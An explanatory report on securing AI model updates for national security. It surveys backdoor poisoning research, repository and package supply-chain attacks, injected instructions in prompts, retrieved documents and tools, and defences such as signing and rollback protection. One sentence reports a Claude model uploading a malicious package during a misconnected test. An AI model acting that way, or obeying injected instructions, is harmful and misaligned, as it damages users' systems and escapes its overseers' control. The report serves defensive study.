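# Secure and reliable software updates for AI systems as a national security requirement

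## What is an update to an AI system, and why does it bear on national security?

A software update is a change to a program after people have begun to use it. Some updates add features, and many repair faults. Governments have long treated updates as a security matter because attackers look for machines that still run faulty versions, and because whoever can send an update can change what thousands of machines do. Both concerns apply to AI systems, which run on ordinary software. But the central part of an AI system is a model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (the model weights) that are learned from data rather than written by programmers.

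For security purposes, an update to an AI system is any change to it after deployment, whether to its weights, instructions, data, tools or software. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI systems every day. The policy question is whether governments should require these updates to be secure and reliable, as they already do for some other products, and what such a requirement could achieve.

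### The parts that change

The US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) counted over 1.6 million users of its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the platform's first six months. Those users also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A user of a defence ministry's assistant sees one text box, but behind it are at least eight parts that different organisations change at different times. The intervals below are rough and vary with the contract.

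| Part | What it is | Who usually changes it | How often | Does the ministry see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that determine behaviour | Supplier | Every few months | Yes on its own network; on the supplier's computers, only if the supplier announces it |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that changes a larger model's behaviour | Supplier, contractor or ministry | Weeks to months | Yes, if it made or installed the file |
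| System prompt | Standing instructions that accompany every request | Supplier and ministry, each for its own part | Days to weeks | Only its own part |
| Filters | Programs that block or record certain requests and answers | Supplier or ministry | At any time | Often only when the assistant starts refusing something |
| Retrieval data | Documents that the assistant searches before it answers | Ministry | Daily | Yes, though few people think of it as an update |
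| Tool connectors | Links to databases, email and other programs | Ministry, contractors, makers of the tools | Weeks | In part: a remote tool can change while the link stays the same |
| Serving software | Programs that load the model and answer requests with it | Cloud provider or open-source project | Weeks | Yes on its own machines, otherwise rarely |
| Drivers | Programs through which other software uses the AI chips | Chip maker | Every month or few months | Yes on its own machines, otherwise rarely |

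The weights get most of the attention, but they change less often than almost anything else in the table. In June 2026 the Department of War moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, into GenAI.mil. A change like that can alter an assistant's answers even though the weights stay the same, because the model has different documents to draw on.

Customers cannot always fix problems with an AI system themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a small incident from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and the agency had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to resolve the problem. Customers may also lack the legal right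 to make changes. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual-property rights from its contractors before it can modify or upgrade military AI systems itself. The Pentagon published a guide on this for its contracting officers in August 2025.

In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and its American and allied partners sensibly advise operators to keep code, models, parameters, configurations, data and tests under version control, so that only validated material runs and every change is recorded. They also advise operators to apply chip makers' patches. These measures cover most of the parts in the table, provided the operator holds them.

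### Hosted models and weights on a closed network

Whether the operator holds the model's weights depends on how the supplier delivers the model. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and customers reach it over a network. The supplier can replace the weights overnight while customers keep sending requests to the same address. This is a convenient way to repair a fault, since one change reaches every customer at once, but a customer may first learn of the change by noticing that the assistant behaves differently. Some suppliers let customers stay on a date-stamped version for a while, but they can still change the filters and serving software around it.

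An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. If the ministry copies such a model onto a closed network, one with no connection to the internet, the model and any flaws in it stay the same until somebody carries in a new file. The supplier cannot switch the model off or tamper with it remotely, but also cannot repair it or withdraw a bad version, and may not even know that the ministry has it.

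Claude's use on American defence systems falls between these cases. The weights are secret, but Anthropic hands the model over to the Department or one of its main contractors. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot then access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot read the Department's prompts. The company told the court that its models cannot be "updated" like conventional software, because a newly trained model has to replace the old one completely. In the broad sense, replacing the whole model is still an update, and about the largest possible. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model before it is used in operations.

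New AI models used to reach closed networks slowly. Microsoft took 18 months to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to its isolated Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set a target of having the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, as a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old model takes far longer. Presumably, then, most of those 18 months went on other work, such as approval and preparing the cloud, and this is the work that must go faster to meet a 30-day target.

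### From training to installation

The update pipeline is the steps and machines an organisation uses to make, store, deliver and install an update. Organisations divide it differently, but seven steps cover most cases.

1. Training: the supplier produces new weights. For other parts of the system, the equivalent is writing the new code, prompt or connector.
2. Evaluation: the supplier tests the result for accuracy, security and unwanted behaviour.
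3. Signing: the supplier packs the files for release and attaches a digital signature.
4. Storage: the supplier places the release in a repository, from which customers or its own servers will fetch it.
5. Delivery: the files travel over a network or, for a closed network, on a disk or through a guarded transfer point.
6. Acceptance: the receiver checks that the files are genuine and runs its own tests.
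7. Installation: the operator loads the new version and directs users' requests to it.

Signing relies on file hashes and digital signatures. A file hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file. A digital signature also shows who issued the file. The issuer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the model is any good, so the NSA and its partners also want a full evaluation before a changed model goes back into service.

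The supplier of a hosted model carries out all seven steps, and the customer usually has no acceptance step of its own. Updates to retrieval data often skip most of these steps. A clerk may write a document and add it to the assistant's search index in an afternoon, with no signature or test.

### Two dangers that pull against each other

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is an update that removes or blocks one. When a vulnerability in a product becomes known, it normally receives a public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and a system that lacks the patch for a vulnerability in it is open to a method of attack that already works.

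*Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which Lai and Spring wrote for CISA, points out that attackers have well-established ways into the parts of an AI system that are not AI. Researchers worry about inputs designed to trick a model into a wrong answer. An attacker can also change the answer by taking over the computer that runs the model, which requires much less ingenuity. Lai and Spring want AI developers to adopt CVE identifiers, as other software developers do. In June 2025, Executive Order 14306 directed US defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to handle AI vulnerabilities through their existing procedures.

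These are reasons to install patches quickly. But the channel that delivers patches can also deliver an attack or a failure, and the more automatic the channel is, the fewer chances people have to notice. An attacker might use it to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in a document. A failure can happen without an attacker if tests miss a mistake in the update.

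American courts spent much of 2026 on this problem. The Department of War had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a legal label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems. In a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied that it had no way to reach a deployed model. The official who had claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation filed a second declaration a week later, which omitted that claim and addressed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government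 said it feared a "poisoned" new version of the model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The judge observed that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection, so the danger was not unique to Anthropic. The government's record also contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to catch hidden biases. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different, more broadly worded statute. On the point about access, the majority answered that the company influences how Claude behaves every time it trains a successor, and that the military cannot rely on models "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought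 that the statute covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Nobody in this litigation produced a poisoned update, and the appeals majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. The judges disagreed about whether a supplier that openly refuses contract terms is a risk in the legal sense. They largely agreed on the technical point that once the supplier has no access to the installed model, it can exert influence only through the next version.

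### What "secure" and "reliable" each add

The definition of information security in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* includes integrity and availability. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and includes ensuring its authenticity. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

A secure update has integrity, meaning that it comes from its apparent issuer, nobody has altered it in transit, and it is the current version rather than an old one with known vulnerabilities. A reliable update arrives when users need it, installs properly and doesn't break what worked before. An update can have one quality without the other. A genuine new model may translate intercepted messages worse than the old one did, and a model with a backdoor may run without faults for a year.

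Reliability in this sense covers more than availability. An assistant can be fully available and answer instantly, yet summarise intelligence reports less accurately than it did last month. Detecting such a decline requires testing, and a known flaw stays unfixed while the tests run.

### Why states care

Updates to AI systems bear on national security partly because many agencies share a few suppliers. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the State Department, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those that began cutting off access, most of them within days. Defence contractors had also built Anthropic's models into their own products. Few suppliers of older software reached so many parts of a government so quickly. A single bad update would not necessarily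 have affected all these customers, because they did not all run the same version in the same place.

A faulty update can do more harm in national security work than in an office assistant. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the work that Claude was doing for national security agencies. The Department of War plans agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a faulty update to a system that helps choose targets could kill people.

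Foreign adversaries are another threat. The law behind the California case dates from a 2010 defence bill, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems exposed. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system at any stage from design to maintenance. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed foreign intelligence services and terrorists among the likely culprits. A hostile service can break into a supplier's computers or recruit one of its employees without owning the company, and the update will then come from a supplier that the ministry has good reason to trust.

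US law protects national security systems most closely. The term covers any information system, run by an agency or on its behalf, that involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, except those for routine business such as payroll and logistics, and any system under permanent protection for classified information. Whether an AI system qualifies depends on its use and network, regardless of the model. The same weights could therefore meet the definition on a classified network but not in a personnel office, and a single update might have to satisfy two sets of rules.

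## How can an attacker use the update path of an AI system?

An attacker who controls an update doesn't have to break into each customer's network, because customers install the attacker's code themselves. The best-documented example involves ordinary software, a network management program called Orion that the Texas company SolarWinds sold to many US federal agencies. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The intruders first inserted harmless test code to check that they could. In February 2020 they began adding a backdoor to a file that SolarWinds then shipped in several Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June.

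*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, describes how the intruders' tool worked. The tool ran on the machine where SolarWinds turned source code into finished software. It checked every second for a new build of Orion and, when it found one, swapped in altered source code before the compiler read it. SolarWinds then signed the finished file as usual. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020) had already concluded from the valid signature that the code was probably inserted before signing. The signature confirmed only that SolarWinds had issued the file and that nobody had altered it afterwards.

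Testing by customers would probably not have helped much either. The backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation. Microsoft found that it then looked for security tools on the machine and for a network name that suggested a test network, and shut itself down if it found either. An agency that tried the update on a test network for a week would have seen Orion working normally. Testing before deployment, which came up in the Anthropic litigation, can therefore miss a malicious update designed to pass it.

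SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among those compromised. The Russians chose targets for their intelligence value. The customers exposed were those who installed updates promptly. A security company found the first evidence in November 2020, about eight months after the first infected update. Trusting an update evidently means trusting every machine that handled it before the supplier signed it, and an AI system's updates pass through more kinds of machine than Orion's did.

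### The steps open to an attacker

| Step | What the attacker must reach | What the attacker gains | Public record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed training data | Web pages or data sets that the supplier will collect | Hidden behaviour in the next model | Research demonstrations |
| Fine-tuning | The smaller data set, or the account, used to adjust a model | Hidden behaviour aimed at one customer or product | Research demonstrations |
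| File conversion | The program or service that repacks the weights | Altered models, or control of the converting machine | Research demonstrations |
| Model repository | An account with a trusted name, or one that resembles it | Code or altered weights on the machines of anyone who fetches the model | Real attacks with malicious code; demonstrations with altered weights |
| Download | Receivers who fetch whatever version is newest | Many installations from a brief compromise | Real attacks |
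| Serving software | A maintainer's publishing key or build system | Control of the machine that runs the model, and the keys stored on it | Repeated real attacks |
| System prompt | The right to edit the live instructions | Changed answers for every user at once | Real incident, apparently by an insider |
| Tools | The tool's publisher account or server | Whatever data and powers the assistant passes to the tool | Real attacks |

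### Training data and fine-tuning

Suppliers collect fresh data for new models, much of it from the public web, so an attacker may only need to publish something that the supplier will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes one way to do this. Some large data sets are only lists of web addresses, and everyone who trains on them downloads the current contents of those addresses. Some of the domain names on those lists had expired, and for about $60 the researchers could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of a data set of 400 million images.

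Whether that share is enough depends on how much poisoned data an attack requires. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A model that learned this pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behave normally.

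One hundred poisoned documents didn't reliably create the backdoor, but 250 did at all four model sizes, even though the largest model read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data, which would make the attack harder as data sets grow. If a roughly constant number of documents is enough, a model's size gives it little protection.

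The experiment is limited evidence of what a real attacker could do. The backdoor it tested made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to a spy, except perhaps for putting an assistant out of action. More complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code on cue, may need many more poisoned documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and leading suppliers' models are much larger. The experiment also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the supplier's filters. Finally, a supplier trains a model further before release, which might weaken the backdoor.

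Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised data set. An attacker needs access to that data set or to the account that runs the job, so an insider or a careless contractor is a bigger risk here than the public web. Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments, in which the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

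According to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, different teams usually handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and each keeps the model in its own storage. If the permissions on that storage are too loose, an insider could alter the weights there, and every product later built on the model would inherit the change. The group describes this as a risk and does not report an incident.

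### Conversion and unsafe file formats

Developers save a model's weights in a file, and some file formats can carry programs as well as numbers. The best-known is pickle, a general Python format that many AI developers adopted for convenience. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. An attacker can write instructions that run any program on the computer that loads the file, while the user may think they are opening a table of numbers. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but the numbers themselves may still encode a backdoor.

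Converting old files to safer formats created a new target for attackers. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, offered a service that did this automatically. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious pickle file to take over the service when it opened the file. The attacker could then have proposed changes to other people's models under the name of the official conversion program. The researchers reported no sign that anybody had done so.

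Conversion can also change how a model behaves. Operators often compress weights by storing each number with fewer digits, so the model fits on cheaper chips. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built models that behaved well at full precision but badly after compression, for example by writing insecure code. In this attack, the attacker publishes the full-precision model and the victim compresses it. If a ministry relies on a supplier's test results for the full-precision weights but runs a compressed version, nobody has tested the model it is using.

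### Repositories and downloads

Developers usually request a model from Hugging Face by its author's name and the model's name. Programs do the same each time they start up or are rebuilt, so whoever controls the name can decide what they receive.

*Model Namespace Reuse*, by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an outsider could take over an organisation's name on Hugging Face. When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name and upload a new model under the old address. If the model disappears with the account, users' programs stop working and they notice. But if the organisation moved the model to another account first, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model, with no interruption for users to notice.

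Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. On each, they found models whose author accounts no longer existed, registered one of the names, and uploaded a model with a hidden program that gave them remote access to the machine running the model. The attack worked on both services and required only a free account. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google has scanned for abandoned models daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025. The researchers did not report any victims, and they removed their backdoors afterwards.

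A simpler method is to give a malicious model a name that resembles a trusted one. On 7 May 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy's description was nearly identical to the original's, but that it included a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The page showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the researchers thought these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the number of victims is unknown.

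Both of these examples used a model's page to deliver an ordinary malicious program. Mithril Security, a French company, showed in 2023 that an attacker could deceive users by changing only the model's weights. Its researchers edited an open model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing and uploaded it under a name one letter different from the original author's. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark.

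Downloading a model by exact version blocks most of these attacks. Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting one specific version each time or, for sensitive work, keeping a checked copy in the operator's own storage. But the operator then receives no updates, even good ones, until someone decides to move to a new version.

### Serving software and the packages around it

Attackers have most often targeted the software around the model. Much of it consists of packages on PyPI, the main public repository for Python programs. An AI application may depend on hundreds of these packages, and many update automatically.

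Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images and video, was an early case. Four malicious versions, released between 4 and 7 December 2024, used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, report that they were available for over 12 hours. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker used two routes. The attacker first tampered with temporary files that the project's automatic build system reused, so the system itself released malicious versions. PyPI's records therefore correctly showed that Ultralytics' normal process had produced them. As with SolarWinds, the attacker tampered with the software before anyone vouched for it. For the second round, the attacker used an old publishing key that the project had never cancelled. Those versions lacked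 the usual build records, which helped investigators tell the two rounds apart.

The attacks of 2026 were aimed at passwords and keys, which are more useful to an attacker than computing time. LiteLLM is a package that lets an application send requests to many suppliers' models through one interface, so it often has access to the passwords and keys for all of them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first attack to 24 March, when two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. The developers believe that the attackers got in through Trivy, a free program that LiteLLM was using to scan its software for vulnerabilities.

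Trivy had been attacked first. According to researchers quoted in Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, an automated program stole an access key from the Trivy project on 28 February. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, repaired the visible damage but left some of the intruders' access in place. A group called TeamPCP then used credentials stolen from each project to enter another. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs) were not affected, because that image specifies exact versions of its components. LiteLLM (2026) later reported that a check of its last 20 versions had found no other signs of compromise.

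In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, this time including its container images. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. The attackers used it to steal access tokens for GitHub, where many projects keep and review their code. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they then used the tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person's approval is a standard defence, but it fails if the attacker can act as both people. The malicious version stole credentials whenever Python started on the machine, and it could download more programs later.

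Two attacks followed the same pattern that autumn. In September, attackers compromised packages from MemTensor to steal credentials, including those for cloud services, source code and package repositories (The Hacker News, *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI*, 2026). A thief with credentials for a package repository can publish the next malicious update. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, and published two malicious versions in roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, 2026). Those versions stole credentials for cloud services and for the automated systems that build and release software (The Hacker News, *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials*, 2026).

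None of these attacks required knowledge of machine learning. Old keys that nobody had cancelled helped the attackers in the Ultralytics case and in both LiteLLM cases, if Trivy's incomplete clean-up counts. AI models may also be a threat. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a security test that its testers had wrongly connected to the internet.

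### System prompts, retrieved documents and tools

The system prompt is the easiest part of an AI system to change because it is ordinary text. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the assistant that the US company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees changing them without review, and monitor the assistant around the clock.

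Users noticed the change within hours because it was crude. A subtler instruction, such as one to play down a country's military activity, might have lasted much longer. Two months after the change, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The public assistant and a government version may use different prompts, but a similar change to the supplier's part of a government prompt would be hard for the customer to spot.

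The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker who controls a filter could similarly switch off its protections for chosen users or requests, while everything looks normal to the people monitoring it. The group also warns that an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an assistant retrieves before it answers, and the model may follow them as if a user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the supplier or to the operator's computers, as long as somebody adds the document to the search index.

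Tools give an attacker access to whatever the assistant is allowed to do. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on a small tool that let AI assistants send email through a service called Postmark. An independent developer had published fifteen harmless versions, then released an update that secretly copied every email to the developer. Anyone who had checked an earlier version before adopting the tool would have found nothing wrong, because the update introduced the copying.

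In July 2025, an outsider inserted instructions into Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped these instructions in an official release. The company said the inserted code did not run because it contained an error.

### Models that change on the device

Checks at download don't protect a model from someone who alters it afterwards. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem on Apple devices, which contain hundreds of small models that sort text messages, rank suggestions and manage the battery. The researchers collected 1,137 model files and bundles from several versions of Apple's operating systems. Eleven were marked as updatable, meaning the device may retrain them to suit its owner. These eleven were copies of three models, which predict interactions, streaming bandwidth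 and whether the owner will use a widget.

The researchers found no signature or other integrity check on the weights when the system loads a model. They then changed 16 bytes in the interaction model's weights, which flipped its answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. Tampering is harder to detect in updatable models, because weights that the device has legitimately retrained also differ from the ones Apple shipped, and personalisation and tampering look the same in an individual file.

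This attack would be harder on an ordinary iPhone, because Apple keeps these system models on a sealed part of the disk and the device verifies the seal when it starts. The researchers made their changes on a virtual test device on which they had already broken Apple's restrictions, and a restart restored the original weights. They also assumed that the updates Apple delivers are genuine, so the study doesn't cover an attack on Apple's pipeline. Agyemang and colleagues did not report the missing check to Apple as a vulnerability, because exploiting it already requires deep control of the device. They recommend checking each file's hash when the system loads it, which would have caught every change they made. That advice probably matters more for equipment without a sealed disk, such as a drone that carries its own model and may spend weeks away from its operators' network.

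### What attackers do now, and what a state would want

Known incidents involve serving software and the packages around it far more often than any other step in the update path. Criminals already know how to attack packages, and they can profit from stolen credentials immediately. But these attacks are also easier to detect, so known incidents are a biased sample. A program that steals passwords has to run on the victim's machine and send the passwords somewhere, and maintainers or security companies often notice within hours. A poisoned model would make no suspicious connections. None of the attacks described here changed the weights of a model that a supplier then released, but it isn't clear who would have detected such a change.

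States are certainly interested in software packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to a surge of attacks on open-source software, though not to AI packages in particular. For a state, a stolen credential may be most useful as a way into a supplier. The supplier's build and release machines are probably the best target for espionage against systems with an internet connection. From there, an attacker can send out genuine updates and pick a few victims among thousands of recipients, as the Russians did with Orion. With a hosted model, an attacker with the same access might be able to change the prompt, the filters and the serving software without customers installing anything.

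The SolarWinds backdoor had to contact a server on the internet for instructions, which it could not do from a closed military or intelligence network. A password stealer on such a network could not send out what it finds. Altered weights need no connection, because the trigger could arrive in an intercepted message or a captured document that analysts feed to the model in their normal work. The model might then leave something out of its summary. This makes training data, fine-tuning and conversion more attractive targets for a state than the record of criminal attacks would suggest.

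Planting such a change in a model would also be much harder than stealing passwords. The attacker would have to get the change into the right version of the right model, keep it subtle enough to pass evaluation, and wait for an agency to install it. Making a 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish is much easier than that. For the next few years, a state that wants results soon will probably still target the software and the people who publish it.

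## How can the receiver check that an update is genuine and current?

Checking digital signatures would stop an outsider who took over an abandoned Hugging Face account from passing off a different model as the original. But an old version with known flaws also has a genuine signature, so the receiver needs another way to tell whether a version is current. A program also has to make these checks before the model runs, and the software that serves models often doesn't.

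### Signing a model

A model is usually a folder of files: the weights, often split into several pieces, plus configuration files and the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers the model can process. If the supplier signed each file separately, the receiver would have many signatures to check, and an attacker could mix genuine files from different versions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over a list of all the files. It favours OpenSSF Model Signing, a format that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published in 2025. The procedure has five steps.

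1. The supplier's program computes a hash of every file in the model. It can split very large files into portions and hash them in parallel.
2. The program writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest, with a fixed order and layout.
3. The supplier signs the manifest. The signature goes into a small separate file, so the method works for any model format.
4. The receiver checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a supplier it has decided to trust.
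5. The receiver hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any file differs, it refuses to load the model.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Mithril Security, for example, could have validly signed its edited model under the lookalike name it used. Google argued in 2023 that signing would make such an attack detectable, because the model would either fail the check or be traceable to its signer. The model would fail the check only if the receiver had specified exactly whose signature to expect. The receiver should also refuse any file in the folder that is missing from the manifest, such as a stray pickle file.

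Suppliers have traditionally kept the same secret signing key for years, which gives thieves plenty of time to steal it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new key to that account. The developer signs and then discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where suppliers can look for signatures they never made. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a model-signing program in April 2025, and Google recommends Sigstore as the default. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that checking these signatures requires access to Sigstore's public servers, so systems on closed networks need ordinary keys or certificates.

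NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and CoSAI describes the catalogue as the first major model repository to offer this at scale. But a signature can stop an attacker only if the receiver checks it, and checking has lagged behind signing. According to Kliukovkin, operators still have to set up the check by hand in most cases.

### Records of how a file was made

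A valid signature doesn't show how the supplier made the file, but provenance records can show some of this. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes in-toto as a framework in which each party that handles a piece of software records what it did. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets rules for such records and for the machines that produce them. The build machine signs a record of the source code and other inputs it used, so a developer can't simply write a misleading one afterwards. At level 3, SLSA's highest for builds, the machine must also prevent one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. The attacker produced the first malicious versions of Ultralytics by planting files in a cache in this way.

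In 2023 Google proposed applying SLSA to AI by treating a training run as a build and the training data as one of its inputs. If a data set turned out to be poisoned, or a training program turned out to have a vulnerability, provenance records would show which models to retrain. Google acknowledged that SLSA needed more work before it could describe data sets and pretrained models properly. Two years later, CoSAI still listed signed provenance as a future feature of the OpenSSF program. An agency that receives a large model today may be able to check who signed it, but will seldom get a verifiable account of the training data.

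CoSAI also wants suppliers to sign statements about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. Each statement would include the model's hash, so the agency could confirm that the supplier tested the same file the agency is about to install. The hashes would not match if the supplier had tested the full-precision weights and the agency was installing a compressed version.

### Genuine signatures on old versions

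In a rollback attack, the attacker tricks a system into installing an old, genuinely signed version with known flaws. An attacker who has a copy of the old release and controls the server or network that delivers updates can do this without stealing a key or altering a file.

The Update Framework is the best-known defence. Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine described it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), and Sigstore uses it to distribute its own root keys. The supplier publishes four kinds of signed file alongside its releases:

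- The root file lists which keys may sign each kind of file, and how many of those keys must sign.
- The targets file lists the hash and size of every release that receivers may install.
- The snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file, since a large supplier may have several.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. The supplier signs a new one at short intervals, often daily.

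Every file has a version number and an expiry date. The receiver gets its first root file with the original software, then checks the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order before it accepts a release.

The supplier can protect the four kinds of key differently. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because a computer connected to the internet has to sign the timestamp file every day. It is also the least useful to a thief, who with that key alone could hide new releases until one of the other files expired, but could not get a false model accepted. The supplier rarely uses the root keys, so it can keep them offline in different places. It can also set a threshold, for example requiring any three of five keyholders to sign, so that one stolen key isn't enough. A threshold fails if one break-in yields enough keys to meet it, much as stolen tokens defeated LiteLLM's approval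 step.

Suppose a supplier released version 7 of a model in March and has since found a serious flaw in it. The current release in December is version 9. The targets and snapshot files have the same version numbers as the model. The supplier has signed one timestamp file a day since 1 January, so the file of 21 March is number 80 and the file of 5 December is number 339. An attacker controls the download server and has kept all the files from March, but has none of the supplier's signing keys.

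| What the attacker sends | What the receiver compares | Why the receiver rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, with the current signed files | The model's hash with the one in the targets file | The hashes differ |
| Old model and old targets file | The targets file's version with the one in the snapshot file | It is 7 and should be 9 |
| Old model, targets file and snapshot file | The snapshot file's version with the one in the timestamp file | It is 7 and should be 9 |
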